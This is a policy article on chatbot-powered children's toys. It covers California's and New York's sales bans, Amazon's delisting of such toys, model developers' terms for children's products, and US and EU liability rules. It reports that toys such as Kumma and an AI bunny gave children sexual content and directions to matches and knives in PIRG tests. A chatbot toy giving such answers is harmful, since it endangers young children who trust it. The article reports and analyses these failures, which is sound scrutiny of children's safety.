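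Supporters say the state will use the four-year pause to catch up with the technology and, in the words of Children Now (2026), the California advocacy group that sponsored the bill, "modernize frameworks" before these toys reach children. But the law does not require this work. It sets up no study, requires no agency to write safety standards and sets no deadline. The ban expires on January 1, 2031, and unless lawmakers act before then, toy makers could return to the California market with no new standard to meet.

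### The case for a pause

Padilla argues that parents already rely on the law to keep poisons and choking hazards out of toys, and that the state should apply the same standards to the technology inside them. Supporters cited the answers AI toys gave about sex, knives and matches in PIRG's 2025 tests. Children Now added that young children often believe a talking machine has human knowledge and authority, so they may follow its bad advice.

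The pediatricians were more concerned about attachment. They argued that companion chatbots imitate empathy and friendship, and that children may come to depend on them without fully understanding that they aren't talking to a person.

The evidence for that concern is mostly about teenagers using chatbots outside toys. The pediatricians cited a survey in which 33% of young people used AI companions for social interaction, and Padilla cited a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a long relationship with a chatbot. This evidence gives reason for caution with younger children but does not show how months of playing with an AI toy affect a four-year-old. PIRG's tests do not show this either, because adults talked to the toys in place of children.

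The gaps in existing law give supporters a stronger argument. When a company knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to remind the user every three hours to take a break. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from showing the minor sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Much of what Kumma told PIRG's researchers was spoken description, which the two rules on sexual content probably would not have prevented.

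### The case against it

The Civil Justice Association of California, one of two registered opponents, argued that the definition of "toy" was so broad that it could cover products few people would call toys. It expected the unclear wording to lead to lawsuits and uneven enforcement. The Assembly later limited the definition to physical products and lowered the age, which partly addresses this objection. There could still be disputes over whether a desk robot that appeals to both adults and 12-year-olds is a toy.

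In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed any ban on the toys, arguing that the bill would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage investment. PIRG's second round of tests gives this argument some support, because Kumma did much better than Alilo's bunny but California will ban sales of both. Toy makers gain nothing in California from better guardrails until 2031, although they still need them to sell elsewhere.

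The Toy Association, the US industry's main trade group, opposes moratoriums and favors studying the issue, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). But in late August it was not registered as an opponent of SB 867; only the Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association were. It was negotiating over two broader California bills on companion chatbots, according to its *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026). Large Western toy makers had few AI toys that a ban would affect, which may explain why the group did not register.

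Miko, which sells AI toys, told Giella that its robot outperformed leading general-purpose models on its internal child-safety tests and that PIRG had found its guardrails the most consistent. PIRG recorded some improvements in 2026. Miko 3 protested less when researchers ended a conversation, and its chatbot could be switched off completely. Miko's internal tests are weaker evidence than PIRG's findings because the company ran them itself. Miko had also told Veltman that the robot processes face images on the device and has a physical camera shutter. Those features protect privacy but do not affect what the robot tells a child.

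On October 13, 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. His veto message warned that this might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). SB 867's sales ban is stricter, because a toy maker cannot avoid it by proving that its product is safe, but it affects far fewer products. Children in California may still be able to use chatbots on other devices, such as tablets.

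### Other states and Congress

| Place | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Four-year ban on toys for children under 16 | Signed September 10, 2026; starts January 1, 2027 |
| New York | Five-year ban on toys for children 12 and younger | Signed November 24, 2026; starts February 22, 2027 |
| Pennsylvania | Three-year moratorium | Introduced in the House |
| Maryland | Safety assessment before sale | Died by June 2026 |
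| US Congress | Regulation of AI toys | Introduced by June 2026 |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's ban at a Harlem toy store (King 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). She said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). That is a larger threat to a seller than California's private lawsuits, which require a family to sue.

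An earlier version of the New York bill would have set up a committee in four years to study the toys' long-term effects on children, according to The Toy Association. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the bill's new article lists only sections on definitions, the ban and enforcement, though another part of the act may order a study.

Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act would have let companies sell AI toys if they first assessed the risks to children. It would also have required toy makers to collect as little data as possible and encrypt it. Violations would have led to penalties of up to $50,000 each and mandatory recalls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*. The bill would have rewarded better guardrails but left toy makers to assess their own products. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) reported in June that the Maryland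 bill had died and that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill.

At least ten states, including Colorado, Georgia and Washington, passed general laws on companion chatbots in the first five months of 2026, according to the Toy Association. Washington's bill required hourly reminders that the user was talking to an AI and restricted features that foster emotional attachment. Laws like this could apply to a toy's chatbot without banning the toy.

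### How shops dropped the toys

Retailers began by removing individual products in November 2026. Walmart, Target and Macy's dropped Contixo's plush cat after NBC News contacted them, and Amazon followed within days. Walmart and Macy's dropped the cat about two weeks before Amazon's wider change, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Amazon also removed a bunny that PIRG had tested and other toys that NBC News and Common Sense Media had flagged.

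Smile, which makes the Leizi AI Companion, said it had pulled some toys itself because of inconsistent replies and "unintended language switching", according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026).

On November 23, more than 150 groups and experts, including the campaign groups Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children and Set@16, wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay. They asked both companies to stop selling AI toys until the toys were proven safe for children, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

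Amazon said on December 2 that it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*). Fairplay announced the same day that Amazon was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots. Amazon has also said it will not sell the toys in California once the state's ban applies.

Fairplay listed Alilo, Contixo, Curio, Ebloma, Fitkol, GoLabs, Miko and Ropet as affected brands, according to Giella. FoloToy and Bondu are not on the list, but it may be incomplete, so their toys may also have been removed. Amazon removed Miko's toys even though PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3, which suggests that Amazon removed the category first and left decisions about individual brands for later.

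AI companions marketed to adults remained on Amazon, and Rachel Franz, a program director at Fairplay, said "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks." eBay had not taken similar action by December 3, and Giella's report contains no reply from the company. Walmart said it blocks AI toys and internet-connected toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements, but did not describe those requirements.

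### What Amazon has not explained

Amazon has said in general terms that a brand must obey privacy law, get parental consent where the law requires it, filter content, and give parents controls and a way to review and delete a child's data. AI toys are now in the same screening tier as life jackets, car tires and fire extinguishers. Amazon may ask sellers of products in that tier for extra liability insurance, outside laboratory testing or repeated testing.

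It is unclear which of these checks apply to AI toys. Insurance would help pay for harm but would not show whether a toy was safe. An outside test would be more useful, but its value would depend on how long testers talked to the toy, since Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda gave their explicit answers in long conversations. A company could easily meet a content filter requirement with a poor filter. For example, FoloToy had its own moderation system when Kumma failed PIRG's first tests.

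Amazon also refers to approving brands. If it checks a brand once and then lets that brand list any toy, a new toy could go on sale untested. An approved toy could also become less safe if its maker later changed the model or the system prompt. Amazon does not appear to have published a list of approved brands, a pass mark or a schedule for retesting. Franz called for a transparent process that involves experts in child development.

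### A law and a store's rule

| | California's law | Amazon's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All makers and sellers in California | Amazon's own store |
| Speed | Almost a year from introduction to taking effect | Announced nine days after the open letter |
| Openness | Public text, votes and objections | General requirements only |
| A toy with good guardrails | Banned | Can win approval |
| End | January 1, 2031, unless lawmakers extend it | Whenever Amazon decides |

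Amazon was faster only if measured from November 2026. PIRG had published its first findings about Kumma more than a year earlier, and the bill had been public since January. Amazon announced its rule eight days after Hochul signed New York's ban and a month before California's was due to start. It would soon have had to identify these toys for customers in both states anyway, so the laws may have influenced Amazon before they took effect. The companies that lost their Amazon listings can still improve their toys, whereas the maker of CloudPets had already closed when the big stores dropped its product.

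The law applies to sellers outside Amazon, including toy shops and eBay, but California and New York together have only about a sixth of the US population. Amazon's rule can protect families in other states, but a company that loses its listing can move to another marketplace or sell from its own website. A California family could also order a toy from a small overseas seller, which would be hard to sue.

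A toy maker might remove a toy's long-term memory and argue that it falls outside California's definition of a companion chatbot because it cannot sustain a relationship across several conversations. Courts would have to decide whether the definition requires that ability or includes it as just one way of meeting a child's social needs. The maker would have difficulty defending a toy it advertises as a friend, with or without long-term memory.

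Changing a toy's age label is a simpler way around either measure. Many sellers on Amazon advertised toys for ages 3 and up in the title but set the age field to 16 to 18. An early version of SB 867 applied to products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children, so such a seller could have cited the age field to argue that the toy was not for children. The final version also covers products marketed for children's play, so the title alone could bring the toy under the ban. Amazon could block listings where the title and age field disagree, but it has not said whether it does. If the seller also changed the title and sold the same toy as a companion for adults, it might stay on Amazon. In California, a court could still consider whether the company had designed it for children.

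## Who is responsible: model developer, toy maker, retailer or parent

Amazon's rule and the state bans keep some AI toys out of shops, but many families already own AI toys. If one tells a child where to find matches, the parents could blame the model developer, the toy maker, the retailer or themselves. US law places most of the duties on the toy maker, which is often the hardest of these companies to reach. EU laws that take effect in stages up to 2030 spread the duties more widely.

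### What model developers allow

Model developers set a minimum age for their own chatbots, but companies that build products on the same models agree to different terms. PIRG compared these terms and tested how developers vet new customers, publishing its findings in March 2026. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* and *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News story, both describe the test.

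| | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Terms for companies building children's products | What it asked PIRG at sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Allowed, but the product must not expose minors to unsuitable content | No substantive questions |
| Google | 13, or younger with a parent-managed account | Forbidden if people under 18 are likely to use the product | No substantive questions |
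| Anthropic | 18 | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Whether the product was for minors |
| xAI | 13 | No matching age limit in its business terms | No substantive questions |

Google has the strictest rule. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers from using its models in a product "directed towards" people under 18 or likely to attract them. But PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, and Thacker found that Bondu used it. A toy maker may have a separate contract with Google, so these findings do not prove a violation.

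Google also opened its own Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, through accounts that parents manage. EPIC and Fairplay (2025) asked the FTC to investigate because children had access unless their parents opted out. Google lets a seven-year-old use its chatbot but does not let another company put the same model in a toy for that child. Google can at least control the guardrails on its own product.

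Anthropic tells organizations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age checks, filters and monitoring, and requires them to disclose that users are talking to an AI. It promises periodic audits, but may not ask a company to add missing safeguards until it finds a high rate of violations, so a toy could reach children without them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans content about sexual fetishes, so Kumma's long conversations would have broken it even in a product for adults.

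OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid developers from exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, or promoting dangerous challenges to them. The policies do not require a toy maker to test its product or tell OpenAI that children will use it.

Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before launching their applications. The following month, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications and switched to monitoring for violations. The additional vetting PIRG calls for would partly restore the earlier approval process, which OpenAI ran when it had far fewer customers.

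The November 2026 policies again require prior approval, but only for intermediaries, which are platforms that give other companies direct access to OpenAI's models. This could help in cases like Alilo's bunny, where OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the toy maker. A toy maker that builds the model into its own product still doesn't need approval.

The policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". Read broadly, this could cover an outsider who deliberately provokes a toy running on OpenAI's model. OpenAI does not appear to have used the rule against PIRG. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG wants companies to let outside researchers test toys before they go on sale.

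### PIRG's charge and the developers' reply

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's testers for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what they planned to build, but the testers still built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on its platform, and others on OpenAI's and Google's, each in less than 15 minutes. NBC's reporters found that Anthropic shows its extra rules on minors to customers who sign up as organizations, but not to those who sign up as individuals.

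The test shows how easily a toy maker can get access to a model, but not how well developers monitor a toy once thousands of children are using it. PIRG also counted more than 20 toys advertised as using OpenAI's models. Some sellers misspelled the models' names or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's, so the count doesn't confirm that the companies are OpenAI customers.

R.J. Cross, who led the work, told Landymore that AI companies were "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it takes action against those who break them. It said it also runs classifiers, programs that look for harmful content, to help keep its services from harming minors.

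Model developers also argue that the toy maker is better placed to protect children. Anthropic describes organizations serving minors as "best situated to understand" how people will use their products. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes these organizations responsible for safeguards against child sexual exploitation, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers who use its models responsible for their users' compliance with the law. The argument has some force because the model receives only text, while the toy maker chooses the child's age range, writes the system prompt and can test the finished toy with its microphone and speaker.

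Model developers could easily do more to find out whether children will use their customers' products. They could ask every new customer, and they could search system prompts for phrases such as "you are a teddy bear". A customer could lie, but the lie would give the developer a clear reason to close the account. A small toy maker cannot retrain the model, so the developer has to fix any weakness that comes from safety training.

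A developer's strongest sanction is to cut off access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. This works only if the toy maker cannot regain access. FoloToy kept advertising GPT-5.1, and Landymore suggests that the company could have opened another account or been using one of OpenAI's downloadable models. A developer cannot switch off a downloadable model running on a toy maker's own servers. The advertisement could also have been false.

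In March 2026, OpenAI released safety policies for teenage users that developers can put in their prompts, covering topics such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026)). OpenAI calls them a starting point. A toy maker could adapt them for a five-year-old, but it would have to decide for itself which answers are suitable.

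### OpenAI and Mattel

OpenAI dealt directly with the toy maker Mattel. Fortune's *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products* (2025) reported that the two companies announced a partnership in June 2025. The consumer group Public Citizen promptly called on Mattel to keep AI out of children's toys.

Mattel had planned to announce its first product with OpenAI in 2025. In December, Axios reported that nothing was coming for the holiday season. Tangermann linked this to the backlash over AI toys in *As Controversy Grows, Mattel Scraps Plans for OpenAI Reveal This Year*. MediaPost's *Mattel Puts Brakes On OpenAI Collaboration* attributes the statement to Mattel, while Common Dreams attributes it to OpenAI. MediaPost adds that the first product would be for "older customers and families", probably because OpenAI's developer platform supports users aged 13 and over.

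That age limit would not be enough in California, where the ban on companion chatbots covers toys for anyone under 16. A game that uses AI without acting as a companion might still be legal.

Padilla, who wrote the California ban, sent the two companies seven questions on January 29, 2026. In his letter, published by the California State Senate (2026), he asked about the products' age range, whether any would act as a friend, how the companies would test them, and whether regulators could see them before launch. He also asked Mattel to confirm that there would be no AI Barbie, as its chief executive, Ynon Kreiz, had suggested. Neither company appears to have published a reply.

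Kreiz left for Paramount in October 2026, and Mattel chose Roger Lynch to succeed him (Zahn, 2026, *It's Official*). As of early December, Mattel and OpenAI do not appear to have released a toy together. If they do, neither could plausibly claim to be unaware of the other's involvement, and a family could sue both in the US.

### What US law requires of the toy maker

The toy maker controls a toy's instructions, filters and stored data, and also writes its advertising. In a March 2026 letter, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand listed claims that AI toys provide "academic tutoring", "daily love" and "a safe, gentle friend" (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They asked the FTC to treat unsupported claims as deceptive and, if necessary, to seek a court order stopping the advertising.

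This is probably the most useful federal law against content failures, because the FTC can challenge a false promise of safety even if no child has been hurt. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned clients after the Kumma tests that "we didn't expect it to say that" would probably not work as a defense, since companies know that language models are unpredictable. A toy maker that promised very little would be harder to pursue.

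COPPA covers data rather than conversation. The FTC published amendments to its COPPA rule in April 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. A toy maker must now:

- get separate consent before giving a child's data to another company, unless the product needs that to work
- name the companies that receive the data, or explain who they are by category, according to the type of notice
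- keep data only as long as it reasonably needs to, under a written retention policy
- run a written security program for children's data
- treat voiceprints and face templates as personal information.

Sending a child's question to a model developer for an answer is part of how an AI toy works, so it would not normally need separate consent. The FTC explained when it issued the amendments that using the conversation to train a model would need separate consent. The ban on indefinite retention matters for companies that store chat logs, as Bondu did.

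The FTC's case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys for ages 6 to 14, shows that the agency can act against an overseas company. The FTC alleged in September 2025 that Apitor's Android app included another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' consent. Apitor was responsible even though it had not written that code. It agreed to a $500,000 penalty, but the settlement suspended payment because the company could not afford it. A family could not have counted on much compensation from Apitor either.

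The same month, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law. None of these companies makes toys, though several supply models to other companies. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

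The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of dangerous products, has narrower powers. The law defines a "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Independent laboratories test children's toys for hazards such as small parts and lead, but the required tests do not cover what a toy says in conversation. In a 2018 notice about internet-connected products, the commission excluded privacy and data security from the hazards it would address.

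A toy that talks about sex would therefore probably fall outside the CPSC's powers. A toy that teaches a child to light a match is a harder case because burns are physical injuries. The commission could argue that the software makes the toy dangerous, but it does not appear to have tried this with an AI toy.

Congress has so far mostly asked questions. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mattel, Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Little Learners Toys and Keyi Robot in December 2025. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, lists their concerns as unsuitable content, data collection and features that keep children playing. In January, Fairplay (2026) reprinted the letter in its own appeal to toy companies. The senators' letter could not force the companies to reply, but it led to the discovery of Miko's exposed audio files.

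Toy makers have usually answered criticism by pointing to their own tests or promising to review their products.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A family that sues over a defective product does not usually have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, which helps because families can rarely find out how a company tested its software. But this rule applies to products, and US courts have traditionally not treated ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide.

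In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also let claims against Google continue, including one that it had supplied a component.

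The distinction is hard to apply to an AI toy. A missing age setting looks like a design defect, but an answer about where to find knives looks like information. The family's lawyer would argue that the missing setting caused the answer, while the company's lawyer would compare the toy to the mushroom guide.

The Florida court ruled before anyone had proved the facts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested the ruling. It does not bind courts in other states, but families can cite it against both the toy maker and the model developer.

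### What retailers control

A marketplace cannot change a toy's answers, but it can remove the toy and contact everyone who bought it. Daily Voice reports that the groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 asked them to warn past buyers and offer refunds. Amazon responded that it requires third-party sellers to obey the law and supports efforts to create "appropriate guardrails". eBay said it continually evaluates its policies and works with regulators. In these responses, neither company accepted responsibility for what a toy says. Amazon began removing most AI toys soon afterward, but the published accounts of the removals do not mention refunds.

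In Britain, the government was also looking into an AI bunny sold on both sites, as were the marketplaces themselves, according to Mortimer.

US law is unsettled on whether a marketplace is responsible for products that other companies sell through it. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control, and the family could not get an answer from the seller. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not the seller under Texas law because it had never owned the product. A California appeals court had ruled the opposite way a year earlier in a case about a laptop battery that caught fire.

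The CPSC treats Amazon as a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers. In January 2025 the commission ordered Amazon to address more than 400,000 hazardous items, including by notifying buyers and giving refunds. Amazon sued to overturn the order. Even if the commission wins, it can act only on hazards within its powers.

### What parents can reasonably do

Parents decide whether to buy the toy, where a child uses it and which age setting to choose, if the toy has one. They can also read transcripts if the toy maker provides them. COPPA gives parents the right to refuse consent and to have a child's data deleted, but it does not require them to supervise conversations.

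A parent who lets a 13- to 17-year-old use OpenAI's own services becomes contractually responsible for that use, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a summary of the agreement for those services. The agreement does not allow younger children to use them. A child with an AI toy may never see these terms, and a parent who agreed to the toy maker's terms may never have agreed to OpenAI's.

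In Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box*, more than eight in ten parents surveyed worried about AI toys collecting personal information, though nearly half had bought or considered buying one. Nearly one in five wanted the toy to act as a friend, and these parents would probably leave a child alone with it more often.

A company could argue in court that a parent was at fault for leaving matches within reach. The parent might reasonably be held responsible for the matches, but has little chance of predicting what a toy will say if its maker cannot. Parents could fairly be blamed more if they ignored a clear warning or switched off a working guardrail.

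### What EU law adds

European law has separate rules for security, safety and compensation. They start on different dates:

| | Dates | Main duties for an AI toy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2, 2025; duty to disclose AI since August 2, 2026; high-risk rules for AI in products from August 2, 2028 | Tell users they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious; more testing and documentation if the toy counts as high-risk |
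| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 11, 2026; other duties from December 11, 2027 | Secure design, security updates and reports of attacks |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products that go on the market after December 9, 2026 | Compensation for harm from defects, including defects in software |
| Toy Safety Regulation | August 1, 2030 | A safety assessment that considers mental health where relevant, and a digital product passport |

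The AI Act's high-risk rules for products were due to apply from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to August 2028. A toy counts as high-risk only if the AI is either the product itself or one of its safety components, and if EU product law also requires an outside assessment of the toy. Many toys do not need one because their makers can check them against recognized standards themselves.

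The ban on manipulation already applies, and the European Parliament cites voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behavior in children as an example. But it covers systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. A toy that repeatedly urged children to do dangerous things could meet that test, but one bad answer about matches might not.

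The Cyber Resilience Act targets security failures like those at CloudPets. It classes internet-connected toys that talk or film as "important" products, which need stricter checks. Companies must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They already must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw. Bondu's open console might not have triggered that duty, because the only known visitors were researchers acting in good faith. Since August 2025, separate rules on radio equipment have required many connected toys to protect personal data.

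Toys can go on sale under the EU's older toy directive, which focuses on physical and chemical dangers, until August 2030. The new regulation will require toy makers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. It does not set a maximum rate of unsuitable answers, so its effect will depend largely on the standards that follow.

The revised liability directive does the most for an injured child. It treats software as a product, counts medically recognized psychological harm as damage, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative can be liable. If there is neither, a fulfillment company that stores and ships the product can be liable. The directive takes effect through national laws, so families could have to wait longer for these protections in a country that misses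 the December 9 deadline.

However, the directive's preamble excludes information from its definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had taken the same view in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours rather than minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. A toy maker could compare its toy's bad advice to that column. The family could reply that the defective product is the software that generated the advice.

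### One toy and one dangerous answer

Suppose a company in Shenzhen, with no office in the US or the EU, sells a talking toy fox on a large marketplace for $60. The fox runs on a US developer's model. In early 2027 it tells a five-year-old where to look for matches and how to light one, and the child is burned.

If the family lives in Texas, it can sue the toy maker, but it would have to serve the papers in China and then try to collect any money there. The company may not answer. Alilo's parent company in Shenzhen did not reply when WSB-TV asked for comment on its AI toy. The FTC could bring a case over false safety claims, but a penalty would not compensate the child, and Apitor's case shows that the company might be unable to pay one.

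The family would probably turn to the marketplace next. Under the Texas ruling, the marketplace would have a strong defense to a product liability claim if it never owned the fox. The family would have a better chance in California, especially if the marketplace had stored and shipped the toy. The state's new ban would also give the family another claim against anyone who sold the toy.

The model developer has money and a US address, but the family first has to identify it. The box may not name the model, and the toy maker may have accessed it through an intermediary. The developer's terms make the toy maker responsible for safety, but they don't bind a child who never agreed to them. The developer would argue that its model is not a product, or that the toy maker caused the injury by failing to add a filter. The Garcia ruling gives the family a reply to the first argument. To answer the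 second, the family would need evidence that the model was unsafe even with reasonable guardrails, or that the developer knew it was supplying a toy maker and did too little.

In France, the family could sue more companies. EU product rules already require a company in the EU to be responsible for a toy's safety paperwork, so the fox should not have been on sale without such a company. If the marketplace had stored the fox in a warehouse in Germany and shipped it from there, the marketplace could be liable as a fulfillment company. The developer could be liable as the maker of a component, though it would have a defense if the defect came from the toy's design or the toy maker's instructions.

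The family has the least protection if the seller mails the fox to them directly from China, because there may be no importer, representative or fulfillment company to sue. The marketplace can be liable only if its page made an average buyer think that the marketplace, or a seller it controlled, was supplying the toy, and the marketplace then failed to identify a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month. If an independent seller is clearly identified on the page, the family may be able to sue only the company in Shenzhen and the model developer.

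If the child had not been burned, a court in either place would have much less to compensate. The family might get a refund, and a regulator could act against the advertising or order the toy withdrawn from sale.

To win any claim, a family would also have to prove what the fox said. The toy maker may keep no transcript or refuse to provide one. The developer may have a copy, but Google, for example, keeps its paying customers' prompts and responses only for "a limited period of time". If the family spent months looking for the toy maker, the developer might have deleted the conversation by then.
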